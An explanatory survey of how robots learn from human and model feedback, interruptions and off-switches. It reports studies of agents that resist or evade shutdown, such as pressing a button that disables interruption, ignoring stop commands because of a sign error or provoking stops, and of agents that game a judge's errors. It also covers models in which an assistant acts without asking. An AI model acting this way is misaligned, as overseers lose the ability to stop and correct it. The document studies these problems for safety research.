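The other way to save human effort is to have a model do the scoring. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, receives the instruction and a video of the attempt and returns a score. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 robot episodes, each with a human-checked score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task complete). The best, an 8-billion-parameter model they trained themselves, was off by 0.67 points on average. OpenAI's GPT-5 was off by 0.81 and the worst model by 1.61. Accuracy also varied widely between laboratories. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on recordings from one laboratory and 1.37 on those from another.

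Part of the difficulty is that robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so a judge trained on them has few failures to learn from. Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

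They then used the scores to train a real arm on two tasks, putting a toy monkey on a towel and opening a drawer. Success rates come from 20 trials each:

| Source of the reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| a person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model made for robotics, had an average error of 0.91 points, only a quarter of a point more than RoboReward's, but its scores were far less effective for training. With 20 trials, the difference between RoboReward's 50% and the person's 75% could be due to chance.

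Newer models do well on easier footage. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a judge to estimate the probability that an attempt succeeded from ten frames. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 95.2% on a type of robot it had trained on and 78.2% on recordings from laboratories and robots that were new to it. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% and 77.8% on the same two sets, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.9% and 73.9%, although both saw only four frames. These general models dropped about as much as the specialised one, so the second set was probably just harder.

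Chen also collected 200 clips from public datasets, but for 65 of them the human labeller couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded. The judge's 93.3% accuracy on this collection excludes those 65, but a judge that supplies rewards during training has to score unclear clips too.

Even a seemingly acceptable error rate can do a lot of damage early in training. Suppose a judge correctly labels 80% of successes and 80% of failures, and the robot succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, as the arm did with the monkey at first. The judge will approve 4 of the 5 successes and 19 of the 95 failures, so 19 of its 23 approvals are wrong. Once the robot succeeds 75% of the time, the judge will approve 65 of 100 attempts, and only 5 of those approvals are wrong.

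*VLAW* (2026), which describes a system that trains a policy and a world model together, reports that its judge approved too many failed attempts when asked for a plain yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 80% substantially reduced false approvals. In the example, a stricter threshold would remove many of the 19 but also some of the 4. The right threshold also depends on the setting, since Chen found that his judge's probabilities were much less reliable on the unfamiliar recordings.

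### What a model judge inherits

People tend to praise a robot less as they get used to it performing well. Scores from a model that stays fixed during training shouldn't fade in this way, and they don't need to be corrected for reaction time. But the model usually produces one score for the whole attempt, so the learner again has to work out which movements led to that score, a problem TAMER left largely to the human trainer.

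Whether a robot can accumulate points without finishing its task depends on when the program gives the score. Lee and colleagues give it once, at the end. If a program instead gave a progress score at every step and stopped at success, an arm that hovered at 4 out of 5 for 30 steps would get 120 points, while an arm that finished immediately would get 5.

The fault behind the false grasp affects model judges as much as human ones. Seen from above, a toy held just over a towel can look the same as a toy lying on it. Chen notes that a judge can't certify what the camera doesn't show, and that a brief spill or slip can fall between two frames. Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. Part of RoboJev's training data consists of clips on which other models agreed, and they may agree because they make the same mistake.

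A model judge may even be easier to fool than a person, since the robot can make thousands of attempts without anyone having to watch. Chen warns that a robot could learn to exploit the judge's errors, and he has not yet used his judge to train one. Lee and colleagues have trained a robot arm with a model judge, but only for 6,000 steps per task, or about 86 full-length attempts, which gave the arm little time to find the judge's errors.

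## What a robot learns from being stopped

A supervisor may press a robot's emergency stop because they disapprove of what it is doing, or only because a colleague has reached across the table. Researchers have proposed two opposite ways for a learning program to handle stops. One keeps stops from affecting what the robot learns, so that it neither avoids nor seeks them. The other treats each stop as a penalty and trains the robot to cause fewer.

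### The warehouse robot

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, made the case for ignoring stops. Their example is a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes inside or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so it earns a reward of 1.0, while sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, which earns nothing. If the robot does one job a day, going outside brings on average

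0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

This is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay in.

The robot has estimated its reward correctly. But the designers meant carrying to be the better job, and the interruptions made it the less rewarding one. If it rained on only three days in ten, carrying would bring 0.7 and the robot would go out. Its choice of job therefore depends on the weather and on how readily the supervisor steps in, neither of which the designers meant to include in the task.

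Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted attempts from the training data, an obvious remedy, is likely to introduce a bias too. Suppose the supervisor stops the robot whenever a box starts to slip on the ramp. If the program deletes those attempts, only the successful crossings remain, and the ramp looks safe.

Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In the warehouse, that means always going out, and as long as the rain and the rescues continue, the robot earns 0.5 a day when it could earn 0.6. This loss is easier to accept if the interruptions will end with training, or if the designers worry more about a robot that evades its supervisor than about a few boxes.

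### Interruption as a change of policy

One solution is to make an interruption a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. When somebody presses the override button, a fixed interruption policy chooses the robot's actions, such as "head indoors" or "stop moving". The learning program treats these actions as if the robot had chosen them itself.

The interruption operator, INT, turns any policy π into an interruptible one:

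INT(π)(a | h) = θ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

Here h is everything that has happened so far, and π(a | h) is the probability of action a given h under the policy. I(h) is 1 when there is a signal to interrupt, 0 when there is none, or a value in between. π_INT is the interruption policy, and θ (theta) is the probability that a signal takes effect. Suppose the supervisor presses the button in the rain and θ is 0.9. Under its own policy, the robot would carry a box with probability 0.8 and go inside with probability 0.2. If it always goes inside under the interruption policy, its overall probability of going inside is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

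A learner is safely interruptible if its policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions, even though it learned from interrupted experience. For any pattern of signals and any interruption policy, there must be some schedule of θ rising towards 1 under which this holds. The comparison starts from the situations the robot actually reached, since it may have made mistakes it can't undo. The strong version of the definition requires the gap in value between the two policies to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time.

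A robot that earns as much as it can, interruptions included, doesn't meet this definition. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a robot that can earn 1 per step where interruptions happen, or 0.9 per step where they never do. With γ = 0.5, the first option is worth 2 without interruptions and the second 1.8. If at least half the signals take effect, the first is worth at most 1.75, so the robot chooses the second. It then stays 0.2 below the best value possible without interruptions, but a supervisor who only counted interventions would see no problem because nobody interrupts it again.

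### One rainy day under two update rules

Suppose the warehouse robot's estimate for going outside stands at 0.8. Once it is outside, carrying a box has a value of 1.0 and heading in has a value of 0. The robot goes out, which earns nothing in itself. It starts to rain, the supervisor presses the button, and the interruption policy heads in. With α = 0.5, and no discounting because everything happens in one day, the new estimates are:

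Q-learning: 0.8 + 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.9

Sarsa: 0.8 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.4

Q-learning updates its estimate using the best action available outside, which is still to carry a box, so the interruption makes no difference. Sarsa uses the next action, which the interruption policy chose. Over many days, the Q-learning estimate approaches 1.0 and the robot goes out, while the Sarsa estimate hovers around 0.5 and the robot stays in.

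Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a small change: the program draws the next action for the update from the robot's own policy, whether or not the robot carried out that action. Under that policy the robot would nearly always carry a box, so the new estimate is usually 0.9, as with Q-learning. HIL-SERL's update for its arm works in much the same way, which should make it less sensitive to interruptions than ordinary Sarsa, although the proofs cover tables of values and not neural networks.

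In practice, Q-learning passes only if the program stores the action the robot actually took and the interruption replaces an action. If the program stored "carry a box, reward 0", the estimate for carrying would fall from 1.0 to 0.5, and the robot would soon choose to stay in. If the supervisor cuts the power and the program records only that the day ended with no reward, Q-learning has no better action to use in its estimate. Its estimate for going outside then settles around 0.5, like Sarsa's.

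### How slowly the guarantee takes hold

The proofs assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and rewards within fixed limits. The updates must shrink at a suitable rate, and the robot must try every action in every situation infinitely often, even as its random experiments become ever rarer. Interruptions can prevent the robot from trying every action often enough. If the supervisor always stops it at the door, for example, it never learns what carrying boxes is worth. So θ must stay below 1 and can approach it only gradually.

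In one schedule that works, on the nth visit to a situation the robot experiments with probability c/√n, and a signal to interrupt fails to take effect with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants of at most 1. With m possible actions, the robot then tries each one with probability of at least

(1/m) × (c/√n) × (c′/√n) = cc′/(mn)

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so over infinitely many visits the robot tries every action infinitely many times. But the sum grows very slowly. With four actions and both constants at 1, a robot that the supervisor tries to interrupt on every visit may try a given action only two or three times in 10,000 visits. On the hundredth visit, a press still has a one in ten chance of having no effect. Setting c′ to 0.1 would reduce that chance to one in a hundred but make the robot's experiments ten times rarer.

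No factory would accept an emergency stop designed to fail some of the time. But if the stop always works, the guarantee no longer covers places where the supervisor always uses it. This hardly matters at the edge of a cliff, since nobody wants the robot to learn by going over. Where the supervisor interrupts only occasionally, the robot still gets enough uninterrupted practice.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved the weak version for an idealised agent that no computer could run. The agent goes through a list of all computable models of its world, acts on the first one that fits everything it has seen, and sometimes explores at random. They offered it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because being shut down lowers its expected reward. They left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without learning values first, can be made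 safely interruptible as easily.

### A button that disables the stop

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested two learning programs on a small grid that stands for a warehouse. The robot has to reach a goal through a narrow corridor. On one square of the corridor, it has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held in place until the attempt ends. The robot can prevent this by first making a detour to step on a button. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for every step, and an attempt lasts at most 100 steps.

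If the direct way takes ten steps, the robot scores 40 when nothing interrupts it and −100 when something does, or −30 on average. If it takes a four-step detour to press the button that disables the interruption, it always scores 36. The robot therefore gets the most reward by disabling the interruption. Leike and colleagues judged the programs by a separate score, hidden from the robot, that counted only the attempts without an interruption. Pressing the button lowers that score by four points because of the detour.

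After a million steps of training, A2C, an on-policy program, had learned to press the button. As the theory predicted, Rainbow, an off-policy relative of Q-learning, had not. But Leike and colleagues first had to change how Rainbow recorded its actions. During an interruption, the robot's policy kept choosing "left", and the interruption replaced this with "up", which held the robot against a wall. Rainbow ignored the interruptions only if it stored "up" rather than "left".

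Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, solved the same grid by teaching the robot not to press the button. Their program shows a supervisor pairs of actions and trains the policy on the answers. In 100 repetitions of the experiment, the policy never pressed the button after training on 50 such questions. The supervisor, however, was another program, which had perfect information about the grid and was programmed to favour actions that did not avoid interruptions. A person can give the same answers only if they recognise what the button does. That is easy on a grid with a dozen squares, but it may not be easy in a house where the robot has found some other way to stop its owner from switching it off.

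### When several robots learn together

A safely interruptible robot can still learn from interruptions to other robots. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for driving fast and lose a little for driving too close to the car in front. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car learns to tailgate because the reward from going faster outweighs the small penalty. Adam then doesn't brake even when there is snow on the road, although his controls still work.

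With several learners there may be no single best policy to compare against, so El Mhamdi and colleagues changed the definition. They require that the robots still explore everything, and that a robot's update after a given action in a given situation doesn't depend on how often interruptions happen. Q-learning meets this definition when every robot can see what all the others did. Bob's car would then learn separate values for "drive on while Adam's car brakes" and "drive on while it doesn't".

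Q-learning fails if each robot sees only its own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues show this with two robots that each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point when their choices match. Suppose the second robot currently favours 1, experiments on one step in five, and picks 0 on half of those. If the first robot chooses 0, it earns a point 10% of the time. If interruptions then force the second robot to choose 1 on 90% of steps, the first robot earns a point for choosing 0 only 1% of the time, and it can't tell why the rate fell.

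El Mhamdi and colleagues propose telling every robot when an interruption happens and dropping that step from every robot's data. The remaining steps are a fair sample because the program removes only single steps, and whether an interruption takes effect on a step doesn't depend on how that step turns out. On the warehouse ramp, however, the supervisor reacted to a slipping box, so deleting whole attempts removed the bad outcomes and kept the good ones. El Mhamdi and colleagues did not extend their proofs to neural networks, which might overfit to the situations that interruptions put the robots in.

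### A robot that understands its own button

In *Interruptibility* (2017), Yudkowsky treats safe interruptibility as part of a larger problem he calls corrigibility, which is how to build an advanced agent that lets its makers correct their mistakes in building it. Safe interruptibility covers only what a robot learns from interruptions that have happened. A system that can reason about its own construction might work out, without ever having been stopped, that it would collect more reward with the stop disabled.

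In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, the interruption is part of the agent's own policy, so the agent's world contains no button to reason about. A real stop control has a switch, a cable and a person within reach of it, and a capable planner could include all of these in its model of the world. The guarantee also gives the robot no reason to protect the control. A warehouse robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again gains nothing by steering around the cable. Learning rules alone don't settle the separate question of whether a machine can have its own reason to accept a shutdown.

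### Stops as penalties

Ignoring stops also discards information. When the operator stops an arm because it is bending a connector, the robot should learn to push less hard. RLIF, published in 2023 by Jianlan Luo and four colleagues, uses this signal for training. The robot gets a reward of −1 whenever a person intervenes and 0 at every other step, and it learns from these rewards through ordinary off-policy reinforcement learning. Nobody has to write a reward for the task, which saves a lot of work if the supervisor's interventions convey what the task is.

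In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to land on the moon under a supervisor that stopped it whenever it came down too fast near the ground. With RLIF, the spacecraft learned to avoid the ground altogether, so it avoided being stopped but failed to land.

To explain this, Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by how it divides its time. For every situation s and action a, d(s, a) is the share of time that the robot spends taking that action in that situation, with later steps counting for less. These shares fix a point in a space of many dimensions, and the points for all possible policies together fill a body with flat sides, a polytope. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor stops the robot for taking action a in situation s, the overall rate of stops is

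I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

This is a weighted sum, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the body. It is therefore lowest on part of the body's surface, which may be a flat side, an edge or a single corner. Pronovost and colleagues call that part the minimal-intervention face.

If a lander can only crash, land or hover, its possible mixtures of these behaviours fill a triangle with one behaviour at each corner. If the supervisor stops only crashes, a lander that spends a fifth of its time crashing has a stop rate of 0.2, and every mixture of landing and hovering has a rate of zero. Those mixtures form the edge from "land" to "hover", and training on stops alone cannot distinguish between points on it. If the supervisor also stops the lander for hovering, only the "land" corner has a stop rate of zero, so the lander can avoid stops only by doing its task.

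Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by how much the true value of the task varies across the face. If landing is worth 1 and hovering 0, the value varies by 1 along the edge and by 0 at the corner. They also prove that no rule for choosing a point on the face suits every task, because for any point chosen, some other point is better for some task.

Like HIL-SERL, RLIF includes a small term that keeps the robot's choices partly random. Though it wasn't designed to, this term also acts as a rule for choosing among behaviours that avoid stops equally well, favouring those with the most varied actions. A lander high above the ground can fire its engines in almost any way without the supervisor stepping in, while close to the ground few ways are safe. The term therefore probably helps to keep the lander in the sky.

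### Combining stops with an earlier policy

A robot in training has usually learned something before the supervisor arrives, for example from demonstrations. RIFT, the method that Pronovost and colleagues propose, uses this earlier policy to choose among the behaviours that avoid stops. It maximises the expected total, over all steps and with later ones discounted, of

−φ(s, a) − ω D(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the earlier policy, D measures how far the new policy's choices in that situation have moved from it, and ω (omega) is a small weight.

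Suppose the earlier policy, at some height, descends with probability 0.8 and climbs with probability 0.2. Where neither action leads to a stop, RIFT in effect rewards each by the logarithm of its probability, which is −0.22 for descending and −1.61 for climbing. With ω = 0.001, the advantage of descending is about 0.0014 per step. This is tiny compared with the penalty of 1 for a stop, so the lander still gives up any habit that gets it stopped. But where the choice doesn't affect whether the lander is stopped, the small advantage determines which action it learns to prefer.

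Pronovost and colleagues prove that the ideal solution to this problem never has more stops than the earlier policy, and has fewer unless that policy already had the minimum. RLIF has no such guarantee, since too strong a preference for random actions can increase the number of stops. The proof does not cover successful landings, which depend entirely on whether the earlier policy encoded some knowledge of the task.

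They also tested this by giving RIFT an earlier policy that had learned only from stops. This policy succeeded in nearly half its attempts, and RIFT hardly improved it, because the policy contained no information that the stops didn't already provide.

In most of the other experiments, an expert policy acted as the supervisor and stopped the robot when the robot's action was worse than the best one by more than a set margin. A small margin makes the supervisor strict and its stops informative. For the lander and for two simulated robots that had to run or walk, RLIF did well with a strict supervisor and worse as the margin grew. RIFT improved on the earlier policy throughout.

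Real supervisors react late, miss mistakes and sometimes stop a robot for nothing. Pronovost and colleagues imitated each of these faults with the lander and measured how often the finished policy landed successfully:

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| no added faults | 62–66% | 99% |
| stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
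| misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
| needless stop in about 80% of attempts | 47% | 92% |
| needless stop in about 99% of attempts | 59% | 61% |

Most of RLIF's figures are uncertain by about 15 to 25 points either way, so the variation in its column means little, apart from the collapse at 32 steps. RIFT's one weakness is needless stops. A missed stop only makes the average penalty smaller, but a needless one also cuts the attempt short. If needless stops are frequent, the lander rarely reaches the ground and gets little practice at landing.

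The supervisor doesn't have to be right about what counts as a good landing. In another test, it stopped the lander at speeds the expert itself used while descending. RIFT learned to descend more slowly than either the expert or the earlier policy, and sometimes to circle round for a second attempt if the first failed.

All these supervisors were programs, and the robots trained for far longer than a person could easily watch. The lander needed 2.5 million steps. If a real robot chose ten actions a second, its supervisor would have to watch for nearly three days without a break. RIFT is a convincing answer to the problem of the hovering lander, but it is not yet practical for a person training a real robot. It also uses only the minimum that a supervisor can provide. An operator who takes over the controls shows the robot a better action, so the robot relies less on an earlier policy to guess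 what the operator wanted.

### A stop that costs something without a penalty

A robot can learn to avoid being stopped even if nobody sets a penalty for stops. Pronovost and colleagues trained the lander with every penalty at zero, which should have left its earlier policy unchanged. But they let the training program treat each stop as the end of the task, and the lander learned to avoid stops. Its success rate collapsed.

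Treating a stop as the end of the task, with no future value, is the same mistake as recording a time-out as a failure. The robot loses the value it could still have expected, and this loss acts as a penalty that is larger the better things were going. RIFT therefore treats a stop as a truncation of the episode. It subtracts the penalty, then adds the discounted estimated value of the situation where the supervisor stopped the robot. If that value is 0.8 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, a penalty of 1 moves the estimate for the last action towards −1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.28, instead of towards −1.

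A robot may also learn to provoke a stop. Many tasks take away a point for every step, to encourage speed. If a robot expects to lose another 20 points before it finishes, a stop that ends the task with a value of zero saves it those 20 points. Leike and colleagues describe both dangers, that a robot will prevent a shutdown and that it will cause one. If a shutdown counts as zero, the robot can gain by doing one or the other unless it expects exactly zero from carrying on.

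### Which stops to learn from

A training program can cut the episode at every stop, then subtract a penalty of 1 from the reward if the robot should learn from the stop and 0 if it should not. The hard part is deciding which stops the robot should learn from.

Whether a stop should count as a penalty usually depends on why the operator pressed the button. If the arm was bending the connector, its behaviour was at fault and should be penalised. If a colleague had reached across the table, the arm did nothing wrong and should still insert plugs there in future. The button sends the same signal in both cases, so the operator would have to add the reason, perhaps by using a second button or by answering a question once the arm has stopped.

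Some causes of interruption lie outside the robot but are still worth learning about. Suppose the warehouse robot could see the clouds before it set out. It could carry boxes on dry days for 1.0 and sort them on wet days for 0.6, averaging 0.8, which is better than always staying in (0.6) or always going out (0.5). To learn this, it has to learn from the interruptions. If its learning rule left them out, it would keep going out in the rain. Orseau and Armstrong mention a similar case, a robot that is switched off every night at two o'clock. It shouldn't resist, but it should put down what it is carrying beforehand, and they think this may need a completely different solution.

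A penalty also rewards every way of avoiding a stop, good or bad. The connector arm can avoid one by pushing more gently or by staying away from the slot. On Leike and colleagues' grid, the agent would get more reward by stepping on the button. RIFT makes such tricks less likely if the earlier policy never used them, but only through the weight ω, which is deliberately small so that the robot will change its habits to avoid stops. If the robot could reach its stop control or get in the way of the person who uses it, putting the control out of reach is safer than relying on the learning rule.

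The two mistakes also differ in how easy they are to notice. If the program ignores a stop that the arm's mistake caused, the arm bends the next connector too, and the operator has to stop it again. If the program penalises a stop that had nothing to do with the arm, the arm may abandon a useful behaviour, and the number of stops goes down, which looks like progress. Needless stops did RIFT little harm until they became very frequent, but those stops were random. Rain stops the warehouse robot only when it is outdoors, so the penalties all fall on the same job. A supervisor can catch this by also counting how often the robot completes the task, since the number of stops alone would have shown no fault in the lander that never came near the ground.

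## When a robot should obey: the off-switch game

Safe interruptibility does not give a robot that plans ahead any reason of its own to leave its off switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when such a robot would have such a reason. In the paper's model, the robot tries to benefit a person without knowing exactly what that person wants, and treats the person's use of the switch as evidence of what they want.

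### Act, switch off or wait

The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan immediately, which bypasses the person and amounts to disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The plan's benefit to the person is U, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for the values U might take.

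Suppose a household robot plans to throw away a pile of papers. If they are rubbish, its owner gains 10 from a tidy desk, and if she still needs them, she loses 12. The robot puts the probability of rubbish at 0.6. Its options are worth:

Act: E[U] = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−12) = 1.2

Switch off: 0

Wait: E[max(U, 0)] = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

E[ ] is the average over everything the robot considers possible. The formula uses max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0, because the owner allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is worth 4.8 more than acting because the owner would prevent a loss of 12 that has a probability of 0.4 (12 × 0.4 = 4.8).

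If the owner always decides correctly, waiting is never the worse choice. max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average can't be lower than the value of either alternative. It is strictly higher if the robot considers both benefit and harm possible.

The result holds only if the owner's decision is related to U. If a faulty fuse cut the robot's power half the time, regardless of what was in the pile, waiting would be worth half of 1.2, and the robot would do better to act immediately.

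### A person who makes mistakes

Now let the owner decide wrongly with probability e, whether the papers are rubbish or not. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e

Waiting and acting are both worth 1.2 when e is 4.8/10.8, or about 0.44. The robot should therefore still wait for an owner who is wrong four times in ten.

A more confident robot should tolerate far fewer errors from its owner. If it puts the probability of rubbish at 0.95, acting is worth 8.9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.1e, where e is the owner's error rate. Waiting is therefore better only if the owner is wrong less than about 6% of the time. As the probability approaches 1, the tolerable error rate falls to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty has reason to wait only if the person is perfectly rational. In this model, whether a robot should defer depends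 on both its own uncertainty and the person's reliability.

Sometimes the robot should not defer to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it, so an off switch within the toddler's reach would only make the journey more dangerous.

But this calculation relies on the robot's own confidence, which may be too high. Suppose the owner is wrong one time in ten, and the robot puts the probability of rubbish at 0.95 when the evidence supports only 0.6. The robot will act without asking. Given the evidence, acting has an expected value of 1.2, while waiting would have had an expected value of 4.9. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that uses machine learning to estimate a person's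 preferences. If the person is not fully rational and the robot's estimates leave out uncertainty, the robot may disable its off switch.

In the Q-OIL recordings, the human's correction was better than the robot's own action in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. If people used an off switch no better than that, their error rate e would be between 0.30 and 0.48. Waiting would then be worth 2.8 at the lowest error rate and 0.8 at the highest, compared with 1.2 for acting. People probably make fewer errors with an off switch, because it is easier to see that a plan is bad than to steer a robot arm out of trouble.

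Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it then couldn't pick a plan worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty lowers the value the robot produces, and that the loss grows with the number of plans available. They also note that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about U. A robot that could learn more about U by reading the papers might disable the switch, read them, and then decide for itself.

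### Obeying an order or inferring its purpose

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends this question to orders of every kind. In its model, a person orders an action at every step and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The reward depends on features of the action, such as its speed or force, and only the person knows how much each feature matters. The robot estimates these weights from the orders it has received and takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

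Suppose an operator orders a gentle push in nine identical situations and a hard push in the tenth because her finger slipped. A robot that obeys literally gets nine out of ten right, while one that infers what she wants can push gently all ten times. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot in their model has a higher expected reward than a literally obedient one unless the person never errs, in which case it always obeys. The eventual advantage is larger when the person is more erratic, but the robot takes longer to gain it because each order gives it less information about what the person wants.

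The advantage comes only from disobeying. As the robot learns, it ends up following only the orders it would have chosen itself. That is welcome when a child in the back of a self-driving car accidentally switches on manual control, but not when the owner takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow.

To tell these cases apart, the robot needs a good model of the person. Suppose the operator's finger didn't slip, and the tenth connector was a stiffer type that she could recognise and the robot could not. The robot's model lacks a feature that matters to her, so it dismisses a correct order as noise. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could perform worse than a robot that followed every order literally. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still outperformed the literal robot.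 Misjudging how erratic the person was did not harm a robot that used a simple estimate of her preferences, choosing the feature weights that made the orders it had heard most likely.

That estimate also provides a test for missing features. An estimate based on a single order should nearly always agree with that order, because some set of weights will usually explain it. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey the first ten orders and count how often the estimate from each order agreed with it. If the two often disagreed, no weights in the model could account for what the person wanted, and the robot went on obeying. Robots with missing features earned more with this test than without it, and robots without missing features earned no less. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

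### A fault the robot cannot detect

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that passes this test and is still dangerous. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot works for a person whose goals it has to learn. Carey's robot mistakes two different actions, one good and one bad, for a single action. Whenever the person orders the good action, the robot records the order as the action it knows, so its predictions look perfect. When the trial period ends, it performs the bad action every time. If the good action was to shut down, the robot will ignore shutdown commands indefinitely.

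In Carey's main example, a risky action is worth 2 half the time and −50 otherwise, and a safe action is always worth 1. Only the person knows which case applies. One robot in ten has a sign error in its program, so it calculates +54 where the true value is −50. This robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, since both 2 and 54 are more than 1. A faulty robot faces the bad case 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the average value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person would do better not to use the robot at all.

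Adding a shutdown command changes nothing, because the faulty robot calculates that carrying on is better. The robot is uncertain, as the off-switch game requires, but the truth is not among the possibilities it considers. The one-in-ten error rate is an assumption. If the error were much rarer, the robot would be worth using, but a faulty one would still have no reason to stop.

Carey then considers a robot with a fixed rule to shut down on command. If the person orders the safe action and shuts the robot down when it does the other one, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This works until the robot finds a way to reach its goal while avoiding the situation where the command takes effect. A large reward for shutting down makes robots that are working correctly shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned fails if it can gain even slightly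 by avoiding the switch. Carey therefore argues for a small, separate shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, and which works even if the rest of the program is wrong.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) presents this as a debate over whether a robot's freedom to disobey is desirable or a flaw, with Milli and Carey on opposite sides. Their positions are similar in practice, since Milli and colleagues want a robot to obey while its models are poor, and Carey thinks a robot that learns its owner's goals can feasibly be built around a verified stop mechanism.

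*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward can satisfy every requirement for an agent that accepts shutdown and correction, so it ranks several separate rewards instead. The agent considers its task only when choosing among options that the safety rewards leave open, so no gain on the task can outweigh a shutdown command. This removes the trade-off behind the off-switch game, but an error in the top-ranked reward would presumably be as hard for the agent to notice as Carey's sign error.

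### When each sees something different

In the off-switch game, the owner knows everything relevant. With a real robot arm, the supervisor and the robot may each know something the other doesn't. The supervisor can see a colleague's hand approaching, for example, while the arm's sensors register a force that the supervisor can't feel. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens in such cases.

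In their example, a software assistant has a piece of code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
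| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees. The average over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best arrangement has the assistant bypass the person half the time, even though both want the same thing and neither has made a mistake.

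If one side sees everything the other sees, it can safely make the decision alone. When each side sees something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always wait if the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but if she knows the full number, it should run one type of code without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send her a short message can also make it wait less. But if it can tell her everything it sees, it can always leave the decision to her without loss.

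These results apply to players who choose the best joint strategy and know the rules of the game. They show that a robot can act without permission and still serve its supervisor well, but they don't help a supervisor tell such a robot from one with Carey's fault. A designer who wants the robot to ask every time has to accept a lower payoff, which in the first example means giving up 0.75.

### Deference as a trained habit

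The robots in these models wait because they calculate that waiting is the better choice. A policy trained by reward or imitation may do no such calculation, and it can keep deferring in situations where deferring does harm. Learned deference is a trained tendency to yield to, wait for or agree with the supervisor, whether or not the supervisor is right. It is easy to show in theory how this tendency could arise.

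Suppose a designer wants the plug-inserting arm to yield readily and adds 0.1 to the reward for every step on which it holds still for the operator. With γ = 0.9, holding still forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Inserting the plug earns 1, but if that takes five more steps, it is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The arm therefore earns more by waiting beside the slot than by inserting the plug, even when the operator has no correction to make.

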